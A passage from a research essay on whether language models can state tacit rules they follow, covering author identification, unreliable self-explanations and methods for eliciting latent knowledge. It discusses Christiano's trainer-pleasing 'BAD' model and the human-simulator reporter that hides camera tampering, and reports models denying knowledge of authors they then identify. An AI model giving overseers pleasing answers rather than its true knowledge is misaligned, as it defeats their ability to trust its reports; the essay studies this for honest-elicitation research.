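The third premise faces a more serious objection. Training text contains descriptions of almost everything, including birds, engines and chess openings. A model may learn from them how to put knowledge into words, and then apply this skill to regularities of language that nobody has described. Linguists do the same, since the first person to describe English adjective order had no earlier description to copy.

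A model could work out a tacit rule of language in two ways. It might have some access to its own internal state and report what it finds there. Or it might work as a linguist does, by producing examples, checking which ones sound right and looking for a pattern. The second way doesn't require access to its internal state. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could compare "the big red ball" with "the red big ball", and "the small blue car" with "the blue small car", then generalise from the results.

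There is some evidence that descriptive skills carry over in this way. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, fine-tuning that contained no judgements of grammar still seemed to let models separate grammar from meaning. Base models, by contrast, could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write ungrammatical ones on purpose. Models can also sometimes describe a function they have learned only from examples.

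Futrell and Mahowald discuss a critics' test in which the invented word "glart" is both the name of a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please". The critics asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended and added that the answer might change if "glart" did not assign subject and object the way English "please" does. This was a single prompt, a method Futrell and Mahowald say they do not generally endorse. The model was also applying documented grammar to a new word, which is easier than describing a regularity for the first time.

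So the third premise is probably true of the descriptions that models can readily give, but doubtful as a limit on what they can describe. The conclusion needs the same correction. Models have probably learned regularities that they have never seen described, but it takes a separate test to find out whether they can describe them.

### Recognising an author

A model's ability to recognise who wrote a text is the strongest natural candidate for such a test. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, explains why training should produce this ability. An economist, a teenager and an engineer writing in a second language will continue the same sentence differently, so a model that picks up clues about the author can predict the next word better. Critics have described the styles of famous novelists, but presumably nobody has described the styles of most users of an online forum.

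Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, measured the ability directly by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it. The models had no web access, other writing samples or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. These comments appeared after the model's training data ended, so it cannot have memorised them.

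Accuracy depended strongly on how much of an author's writing the model was likely to have seen. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it reported knowing well, but none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. The second premise would predict this, since a model can learn an author's habits only from that author's text. More reasoning helped most with authors the model knew slightly. For Reddit users that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort.

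These results show that the models can identify authors, but style may be only part of the reason. A text's topic also narrows down who could have written it, and the models saw the whole text. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly protects its author, which suggests that some of the clues are in its content rather than its style.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, show how much topic can contribute to identifying an author. They gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors. One model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers, though the human figure is a poor baseline because guessing would give 20%. Gloire and Mitra then took the smallest set of candidates whose combined probability, according to the model, was at least half.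 When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, this set averaged 1.8 people and included the true author 84% of the time. When they were experts on closely related topics, chosen using the OpenAlex database, the set grew to 2.8 people and included the true author only about 51% of the time. A random set of that size would include the true author about 56% of the time, so in this harder condition the abstracts seem to have given the model no useful sign of the author beyond the topic.

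Other evidence points more clearly to style. *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) found that models could detect a change of author between individual sentences, and that the newest models may respond to style independently of content more than earlier research had suggested. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing Claude Opus 4.7 on her own unpublished writing. The model named her from 125 words of a draft political column, and also from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She had never published film reviews or fiction, so her usual topics can hardly explain all of these successes.

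Piper's tests were informal, and one reader suggested that the model names her because she is known for playing this guessing game. The model failed to identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names. But when she gave it one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. If so, the model may have learned patterns in a group's language that no member has described. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers repeated her result with a passage from his 2019 book, but the model may have been trained on the book.

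To help settle the matter, *Truesight* proposes three controls: masking names and places, paraphrasing texts to change their style but not their meaning, and recruiting authors whose writing has never been online. If accuracy stayed high after masking but fell sharply after paraphrasing, style would be the likely explanation.

### The reasons models give

When a model names the author of a text, it states its conclusion, but the connection between the text's features and the author may remain tacit. Piper found that the models' explanations were often "absolute nonsense". Claude's explanation was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. Piper is associated with effective altruism, but she doubts that claim about the film. ChatGPT's explanation was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. She suspects that the models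 pick up on tiny habits of style and invent the reasons afterwards.

Her suspicion is hard to check because nobody knows which features the models used. Desai and colleagues tested one stated reason in a related task, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text must predate language models. The researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. At most four of the 190 verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. So the date was seldom decisive, even though the model sometimes cited it.

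Some of the explanations in that study were informative. Different models largely pointed to the same evidence, and their reasons matched earlier research on AI writing, although this match is weaker evidence because the models may have read that research. Asking for observations before the verdict also made the judgements more accurate. When AI prose was based on a person's ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at identifying the source of the ideas rose by more than 10 percentage points. Writing down the evidence seems to have helped the model use it, which suggests that the observations were relevant to the answer.

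*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is a much smaller study that compared models' explanations with their performance. Six models had to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the weaker models usually assigned it to an adult. After each attempt in most conditions, Lee gave the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and often appeared to diagnose its own mistake. Yet when it saw the answers without added context, it made the fewest correct matches, 23%, and had the highest average confidence, 88%. The study used only three texts, chosen because they go against expectations, so it provides little evidence about how well models guess ages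 in general. It does show that a model can explain an error fluently without being good at the task.

Another approach is to have a model describe a style and then test how useful the description is. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, did this with blog posts from 2004. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read one post by each author and described its style. Models then tried to identify who wrote other posts, using these descriptions instead of the sample posts. The descriptions were much shorter than the samples, but accuracy was somewhat lower, so they evidently left out some of what identified each author. A stronger model with more than one sample per author might leave out less.

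A refusal is no easier to interpret than a bad explanation, because it need not mean that the model is ignorant. *Truesight* points out that developers may have trained models not to speculate about people. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, and some of its refusals stated that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. In other sessions it made the same inference with above-chance accuracy. A blogger reports in *claude knows who you are* that Claude answers that it doesn't know him, yet reliably identifies him from his writing. Desai and colleagues found that a model's own rating of how well it knows an author predicted its success, and the blogger's case seems to be an exception.

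Author recognition therefore partly supports the argument. Models have learned regularities that probably nobody has described, and their explanations do not reliably identify what they use to recognize an author. The evidence does not yet show that models cannot describe these regularities, because the studies did not start with a known description to check the models' answers against.

### Facts that nobody has stated

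When a model guesses who wrote a text, researchers can check the guess against the author's name. Most undocumented facts about language have no known answer to check against, so researchers have to establish that something is a fact before they can credit a model with knowing it.

Trott's *Language models and the ineffable* describes a general form of this problem. A researcher can test a text-only model on an ability only by expressing that ability in language, as a set of questions and answers. If the ability can be expressed this way, a model could in principle have learned the right responses from text, perhaps by a different route from the one people use. An ability that cannot be expressed in language is therefore practically impossible to test in such a model.

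Tacit facts about language are easier to test, because a test can display a regularity without describing it. The minimal pair "the big red ball" and "the red big ball" does not state the rule that size adjectives usually come before colour adjectives. The researcher still has to establish which phrase is acceptable from a large body of text, speakers' judgements, or preferably both. The regularity should also hold in texts that were not used to find it, since anyone who searches enough text for patterns will find some that arose by chance.

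A model's predictions alone cannot establish a fact about human language. If a model assigns a higher probability to one word order, but people show no preference for it in their writing or judgements, the researcher has probably found a quirk of the model. Researchers can still use models to find possible facts about language, as long as they confirm them with evidence from people.

It is also hard to be sure that nobody has described the regularity before. Zimmerman and colleagues could search training text for exact strings from their invented languages, but a linguist might have described a real rule of English in many different words, or in another language. Later models may also learn a newly discovered rule from the publication that reports it, so researchers would have to keep the rule private until they had finished testing, or use models whose training text ended before the publication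 appeared.

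## Why a model may give the answer a person would give

Suppose researchers have found an undocumented rule of English, confirmed it in a large body of text and kept it private. They ask a model for the rule, and it answers that there isn't one. Most native speakers would say the same, so this may be a human-imitating answer, which is one the model gives because a person would give it or approve of it, regardless of what the model's own information implies.

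### What Alice says and what she thinks

Paul Christiano described the underlying problem in 2020, using the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with her actual words and adjust the model. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, since they explain what she says. It may still be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" The trainers could then access this knowledge only indirectly, for example by asking what Alice would say in various situations.

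Christiano calls such information inaccessible. He counts information as accessible if it can be reached by checking or transfer, in any number of steps. Checking means that the trainers test a claim themselves, even if only once during training, with the help of other accessible information. Transfer can occur when the simplest model that gives one piece of accessible information also happens to give another. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month, especially if it works by simulating physics, because its users can run the simulation for longer. Christiano was unsure how far anyone can rely on transfer.

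Christiano thought transfer was particularly unlikely for Alice's thoughts. Predicting her words and reporting her thoughts take almost the same work, but reporting also needs a "last mile", extra machinery that turns the model's inner representation into a description people can understand. Training on predictions alone never rewards that machinery. He compares this to human intuition, as when someone feels sure that software will be hard to maintain but can say little to support it except that such feelings have usually been right.

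A model's knowledge of adjective order is in a similar position, because pre-training checks how well the model predicts phrases like "the big red ball" but never how well it describes what produces those predictions.

### Three models that could answer

Christiano compares three models. The first, M, makes the predictions and reports only accessible facts. The second, M*, contains everything in M plus the machinery needed to report what Alice is thinking. Because M* is more complex than M, training will produce it only if the trainers reward something M cannot do. This seems easy, because M does not give believable accounts of Alice's thoughts. The trainers could reward answers that are correct where they can check them, and plausible and consistent where they cannot.

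But a trainer-pleasing model, which Christiano labels BAD, would also earn this reward. Asked a question, it works out which answer its trainers will like best and gives that answer. Let L(x, y) be the loss, or penalty, that training assigns to answer y to question x. The trainer-pleasing model outputs

y = the answer for which L(x, y) is smallest.

A model that gives the answers it expects trainers to rate highest achieves the lowest possible loss if it predicts the loss correctly. M*, which gives the true answer, does equally well only if the true answer is always among those the trainers rate highest. When the truth looks slightly wrong to them, M* has a higher loss.

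The loss therefore does not favour M*, and the outcome depends on which model is easier to learn. M's existing machinery can predict what the trainers will like, because that is a question about human behaviour. The trainer-pleasing model only needs to answer that question instead of the original one, whereas M* needs new machinery to put hidden facts into words. A weak M may not predict its trainers well enough for this to work. Christiano expected that by the time models reach human level, the trainer-pleasing model would do as well in training as M*.

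He also saw a reason why a model might report the truth directly: doing so would take less computation than working out what is true and then deciding what to say, as the trainer-pleasing model must. But he did not see how to exploit this, because training that favours low computation over simplicity would probably produce less capable models.

### Reporting the facts or simulating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the problem more precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing sequences of actions, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that picture, the prediction model must in some way have represented the tampering. The trainers therefore add a second component,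 the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in situations that people cannot follow.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the prediction model's picture of the world into human terms. If the prediction model tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

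If people label every training example correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that work even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because it could produce the simulator. They did not establish how likely that outcome is.

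### Folk rules of language

A well-known folk rule of English punctuation is to put a comma where you would pause. Speakers often pause after a long subject, as in "The woman who bought my grandmother's old house is a dentist", but careful writers put no comma after "house". A model that has learned their habit will assign a low probability to a comma there. If asked when to use commas, it might still answer "where you would pause", because many people say that. A current model would more likely give the textbook rule, since style guides explain it. If nobody had written down the real rule, the model would have no textbook rule to give instead of the folk rule.

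A base model that gives the folk rule is doing what it was trained to do. If a document contains an interviewer's question about grammar, the best prediction of what follows is whatever the interviewee would say, mistakes included. Post-training could correct this tendency or strengthen it, depending on who rates the answers. Raters who cannot state a rule can only judge whether a description sounds right, and a familiar folk rule may well sound better to them than a true description they have never heard. Their errors would then favour the human simulator, as labelling errors do in the vault story.

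A model's reply that "there is no rule" is very weak evidence about whether it has learned the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model that has learned the rule gives this reply 90% of the time, and one that has not gives it 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should then lower the probability that the model has learned the rule only from 50% to about 49%, which is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95).

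Researchers who study language can compare the rule a model states with the probabilities it assigns to sentences. If the two disagree on a set of minimal pairs, the stated rule cannot be what guides the model's predictions. If they agree, the model may still have inferred the rule as any outsider could, so researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether it has special access to its own workings.

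### Testing whether honesty carries over

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment with a model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen no large collection of translations. The trainers, who speak only English, want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check some grammar answers in a textbook and some definitions in a dictionary. They cannot judge tone, such as whether a writer seems angry or sad, beyond what the literal meanings suggest. Yet the model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word.

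| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | **tested** |

The trainers fill in every cell but the last, and the experiment measures whether the model answers questions about tone accurately without being trained to. People who speak both languages grade those answers at the end. Because tone may be harder than grammar, Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same category, one trained on correct answers in that category and one not.

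In the simplest version, the trainers don't train the model to give plausible answers. Christiano guessed that this version would fail, and that training for plausibility would make success much more likely. Someone who knows no French can tell that "en colère means 'angry'" does not answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. Saying that the word "fin" suggests sadness does answer it, correctly or not. The trainers could also check answers for consistency, by comparing the claimed tone with the literal meaning or by asking about the same construction in several contexts. A model that passed all these checks would have to be either truthful or very good at bluffing. Because the model has also learned to be accurate about grammar and definitions, the easiest policy to learn might be to tell the truth about everything.

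Researchers could also divide the knowledge by language, training a model on questions about German and Spanish and testing it on French, or by reading level, training it on sentences that a 13-year-old could read and testing it on university-level prose. Models usually generalise better from many categories, but Christiano wanted only three to five because he thought the real problem also involves only a few large jumps. These run from questions that people answer at a glance to those that need careful thought, then to those that need exhaustive analysis, and finally to those that people never get right.

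He put the chance of a strong positive result at "maybe ~50%". He did not expect a model like GPT-3 to be trainer-pleasing, and thought failures at this stage would probably have more ordinary causes. A negative result would therefore have shown that honest reporting did not carry over, but not that the model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

One reader who commented on the proposal put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The reader argued that training for plausible answers is known to produce answers that are plausible but often wrong. The checks would rule out some bad policies, but complete honesty, frequent inaccuracy and everything in between would remain equally consistent with the training. Christiano replied that answers that stay coherent under many different checks are hard to produce without understanding what the words mean to people. He suggested that enough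 checks might leave only a few separate policies, of which honesty could be the easiest to learn, though he conceded that this was too optimistic if taken literally. He also said that nobody had properly tried the idea, for example by asking several questions about one text and checking that the answers agreed. The reader agreed on this last point and thought the experiment was worth doing.

The reader's objection seems strong for tone, because an answer such as "sad" implies very little that trainers could check. A stated rule of grammar is easier to check, because it implies whether each sentence it covers is grammatical, and trainers can compare those implications with the model's separate judgements of the sentences. This check could still fail if the judgements also imitate people who believe the folk rule.

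Another commenter argued that training on correct answers about tone may teach a model something new about tone, as well as how to report what it already knows. If such a model gave coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only for coherence did so 17% of the time, part of the gap could be a difference in knowledge rather than in honesty. Christiano said he would tentatively count this result as negative, but would also want to see how the gap changed with larger models and what the individual errors looked like.

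His main worry was that the test might be too easy. The training text already contains honest answers to questions about French and hardly any convincing bluffs. A model might succeed for that reason and still fail on subjects that no human understands. He suggested testing whether a system that plays the computer game StarCraft could explain what was happening, with no text about the game in its training data. Documented grammar has the same weakness as French, since the training text includes a great deal about language. An undocumented rule of English is closer to the StarCraft case, although the training text will still include honest explanations of many other rules.

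### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, relied on consistency alone and dropped the correct answers altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a base model a set of unlabelled claims, such as solutions to maths problems, and looks for the set of true and false labels that fits together best. It scores a labelled set D as

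U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D).

The sum measures how well the model can predict the label yᵢ of each claim xᵢ from all the other labelled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α balances the two terms. Without a penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by giving every claim the same label.

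The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores helps the search recover from bad early guesses. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labelled claims or put them in its prompt as examples.

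With Llama 3 base models, this method worked as well as training on correct labels for judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The labels with random errors gave worse results, and they thought this was because the model's own labels better matched its understanding of the task.

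The task most relevant to tacit knowledge was guessing an author's gender. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five human annotators who tried 100 pairs were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time, with or without correct labels. If it had been imitating the annotators' answers, it should have scored about 60%, so on this task it seems to have used information that people mostly lack or cannot apply. But the model was not asked which features of the writing indicated the author's gender, so the result concerns its ability to judge examples, not to state a rule.

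In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the base model had less hidden knowledge to elicit than earlier results had suggested. When they asked it about gender directly, with no examples, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. With correct labels it reached about 78%. They were unsure why the two no-example figures differed, but the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the model's scores.

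They also found that much simpler methods did almost as well. On the maths, misconception and helpfulness tasks, they put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped mainly by making the task and its format clear. Much of the models' apparent ignorance was therefore a failure to understand the request. Using the models' own answers as examples, and removing contradictions between them, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

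Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original method's results. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They also noticed that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task depended on the correct labels, which may have inflated its scores. The success of their simpler methods still supports the idea that a base model can often produce good labels for itself.

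A search for consistency may not find a fact that contradicts what people believe. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses several methods of this kind and proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. For statements about language, those expectations come largely from what people have written. If people consistently repeat a wrong folk rule, labels based on that rule may be as consistent with one another as the true labels are. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their own methods may fail for this reason when a false human belief is consistent and salient to the model.

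Wen and colleagues included a task on which they expected their method to fail. They invented a preference for poems that mention the word "sun" and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. The model had no way of knowing about the preference, so the method had no such knowledge to bring out. The result shows that the method settles on whatever concept the question suggests to the model, which may not be the one the researcher has in mind.

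### When something stands out more than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under less favourable conditions. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tried several kinds of prompting, as well as probes for a true-or-false signal in the model's activations. Some probes used no labels. Another was trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions. The researchers did not run internal coherence maximization itself or any fine-tuning, but they included a prompting method that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels.

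In one set of tests, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, which could distract from the truth. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution shifted the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was evidently more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

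The researchers also used politicians' statements that people had labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Only methods that combined many probes avoided this. A researcher who used one of the other methods to test whether a model accepts an undocumented rule could similarly get labels that reflect how formal or educated a sentence sounds.

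A second challenge was a lopsided training set. The methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, given training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded 0.75, and only with the larger model, where it scored 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the smaller one. On maths problems the effect was less predictable, and two kinds of probe did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set.

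For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the political claims scores near the middle of the scale. Their index for this is 50% when the two kinds of claim receive the same spread of scores and approaches 100% when the political claims cluster in the middle. Every method scored below 60%, including some that judged the maths well. The same overconfidence would be a problem in research on tacit rules, because a regularity may have no short statement, and a method that cannot show this will give some statement a high score anyway.

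Canavan and colleagues also combined a consistency requirement with correct answers to easy questions, much as Christiano had proposed. This helped only sometimes. It was a limited test of his idea, because they required only that a claim and its denial receive opposite scores, and the easy questions were all about the sizes of numbers. Christiano had imagined people checking a model's answers against one another in many different ways, on questions closely related to the ones they could not judge.

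In practice, people would use these methods where they have no correct answers, so a failure could go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways that people would miss. A method that relied on the wrong feature would still produce confident labels.

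## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge that does not come out

When a model fails to state a rule, it may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but not produce it. Its answer can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the test and see whether the answer improves. Psychologists have long done this with people who cannot explain what they have learned.

### Five explanations

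Suppose a model's probabilities follow an undocumented rule of English on hundreds of minimal pairs, but when researchers ask for the rule, the model gives a wrong one or answers that there is none. At least five explanations are possible:

- No general rule: the model relies on stored phrases, or on something else that happens to agree with the rule on the pairs tested.
- Out of reach: a common internal cause guides the predictions, but the model lacks the machinery to turn it into a description (Christiano's "last mile").
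- Not called up: the model could state the rule, but this particular request doesn't bring it out.
- Human-imitating answer: the model answers as a person would.
- No short statement: the predictions depend on too many small influences for a sentence or two to capture.

Researchers could try four changes. They could give the model a hint, for example that the rule involves the length of the subject. They could offer several candidate rules and ask it to choose one. They could let it reason for longer. Or they could briefly train it to report other rules it follows, and then ask about this one. The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation. These are inferences, not experimental results.

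| Explanation | A hint | Multiple-choice options | More time to reason | A little training in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general rule | No more help than a wrong hint | About chance | Some gain, if it can generalise from stored phrases | More fluent answers, but no more accurate |
| Out of reach | Little help | About chance, if it has to answer at once | Some gain, if it can study its own examples | Little gain, since new machinery should take much more training |
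| Not called up | Large gain from a right hint, none from a wrong one | Well above chance | Some gain | Quick gain that carries over to other rules |
| Human-imitating answer | Little help if people would still reject the rule | Chooses the folk rule, so below chance when that is an option | Same answer, better defended | Gain only if the training rewards true answers that people would reject |
| No short statement | Partial improvement | Chooses the closest approximation | Longer answers with more exceptions | Better approximations, still less accurate than the predictions |

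The rows for "no general rule" and "out of reach" are almost the same. In both cases the model might still work out a rule from its own examples, as a linguist would. Asking more questions will probably not distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to return to the model's probabilities and test them on unfamiliar words. A model with a general rule should still follow it with these words, while a model that relies on stored phrases should do much worse.

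Training results can be ambiguous too. *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common behaviour. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of data left out of the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) first trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between, then asked them what weights they were using. Training the models to report their weights raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75.

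These gains could mean that the models already had the information and learned to answer the question. The training could also have built a new connection, especially in *Looking Inward*, which used 30,000 examples. Knowing how quickly accuracy rose would help distinguish these explanations. If a few dozen examples produced most of the gain, it would be more likely that the models already had the information.

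### Learning a grammar of letters

The psychologist Arthur Reber began the study of what he called implicit learning in 1967 with an artificial grammar. It was a small network of routes, and following a route from the start to an end produced a string of letters such as MVT or VXVRXR. Reber had people memorise some of these strings. He then told them that rules governed the order of the letters, but not what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

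Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, report that people sorted 79% of the new strings correctly. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, put the figure at 69%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, yet the participants could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned abstract rules unconsciously, much as children were thought to learn the grammar of their first language.

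Later researchers measured how much people could put into words. Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 experiment in which Robert Mathews and colleagues repeatedly asked participants to give complete instructions for sorting the strings. People who had not seen the training strings then followed these instructions and did better than chance, but always worse than the people who had given them. In 1991, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry simulated applying participants' stated rules exactly. The simulation sorted 53% of strings correctly, compared with 63% for the participants. People could therefore state some of what they used, but not all of it.

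This method suits language models well. A researcher can give a model's stated rule to another person or model and compare the judgements they make with it to the first model's own predictions. The researcher then does not need to decide whether the rule sounds right.

### Asking about the right thing

Participants in Reber's experiment may have failed to state the rules because they had learned something else. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether people had only noticed which pairs of letters were allowed. People were only slightly better than chance at rejecting ungrammatical strings made of permitted pairs in the wrong places. Their ability to recognise permitted pairs seemed enough to explain how well they did on a standard test. Someone who knows that "VX" is common and "XT" is not can sort many strings correctly, but will have little to say when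 asked for the grammar's rules.

Later work found that people who study whole strings learn more than pairs of symbols. Dienes and Berry cite experiments in which these people could apply what they had learned to a new set of symbols, while people who had studied only pairs could not.

Shanks and St. John proposed two criteria for deciding whether people have learned something without being aware of it. Under the Information Criterion, the awareness test must cover the information that drives performance. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, it must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, which in practice means detecting that knowledge at least as well as the performance test does.

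They illustrate both with a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. A target digit appeared in one of four quarters of a screen on six simple trials, and then among 36 digits on a seventh. Its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. People became faster at finding it over thousands of repetitions and slowed down when the researchers changed the rules, but none of them could report a rule.

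Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could report a complete sequence of four positions and the resulting fifth. Yet the position on trial 6 alone helped predict the next one. If the target was in quarter A on that trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in A or D as in B or C. A person who had noticed this could respond faster and explain why, and the researchers would still have counted them as unaware. The experiment therefore failed the Information Criterion.

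The interview probably failed the Sensitivity Criterion as well. The speed test gave people reminders of what they had learned, including the screen, the keys and the previous trial, whereas the interview relied on unaided memory. Shanks and St. John cite work by Nelson showing that recognition tests pick up items that free recall misses, but not the other way round. People may also assume that an interviewer wants only complete rules, and so not mention the fragments they remember.

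Both criteria also apply to language models. The model described earlier stores one number for each adjective, based on how far from the noun it tends to stand. If researchers ask why "big" comes before "red" and expect the answer "size before colour", they are asking for a rule the model does not use. A better question would be which of several adjectives usually stands furthest from the noun. To meet the Sensitivity Criterion, researchers can use the same sentences to measure probabilities and to ask questions.

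Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because questioning people can change what they know. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment on learned associations in which people appeared to be aware of 18% of the relationships, but 77% when the researchers also asked about them during learning. An ordinary question leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so researchers can ask thousands of questions in separate conversations without one affecting the next. Within a conversation, a question can still give away part of the answer.

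The conclusions Shanks and St. John drew about awareness do not apply to language models. They argued that if enough cues could bring knowledge to consciousness, people had probably been conscious of it when they learned it. They also found no satisfactory demonstration of unconscious learning. If enough cues get a model to state a rule, that shows only that the rule is accessible under some request, unless the cues themselves taught the model the rule.

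### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Dienes and Berry thought that the absence of a verbal explanation was too weak a test of implicit knowledge, and that requiring people to fail every sensitive test was too strict. They preferred to ask whether people know that they have the knowledge. Two criteria make this measurable:

- Under the guessing criterion, knowledge is implicit if people do better than chance on the answers for which they say they are guessing.
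- Under the zero-correlation criterion, knowledge is implicit if people's confidence is unrelated to whether their answers are right.

The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an artificial-grammar result that met both criteria. When people said they were literally guessing, they were right 65% of the time, and their confidence did not reliably rise with accuracy. The result came from only about ten people. Dienes and Berry also describe an experiment by Chan in which some people memorised strings and others looked for rules. The two groups were equally accurate, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.20 for the memorisers and 0.54 for the rule-seekers. Other researchers did find that people who memorised were more confident when they were correct, so the effect depends on the materials.

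One reason to think these criteria pick out a distinct kind of knowledge is that distraction affects it differently. When people had to produce random numbers while sorting strings, they became less accurate on answers they had some confidence in, but not on answers they called guesses.

Researchers could easily apply both criteria to a model, but the criteria would miss much of the relevant tacit knowledge. They test whether someone knows that they know something, which is different from being able to say what they know. Dienes and Berry point out that people are often very confident about what is grammatical in their own language and still cannot say why. A native speaker who is sure that "red big dog" is wrong has tacit knowledge of adjective order, but fails the guessing criterion because they are not guessing. A model's report that it is guessing also may not reflect its state, since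 it may have learned from people when to say so.

### Plausible explanations

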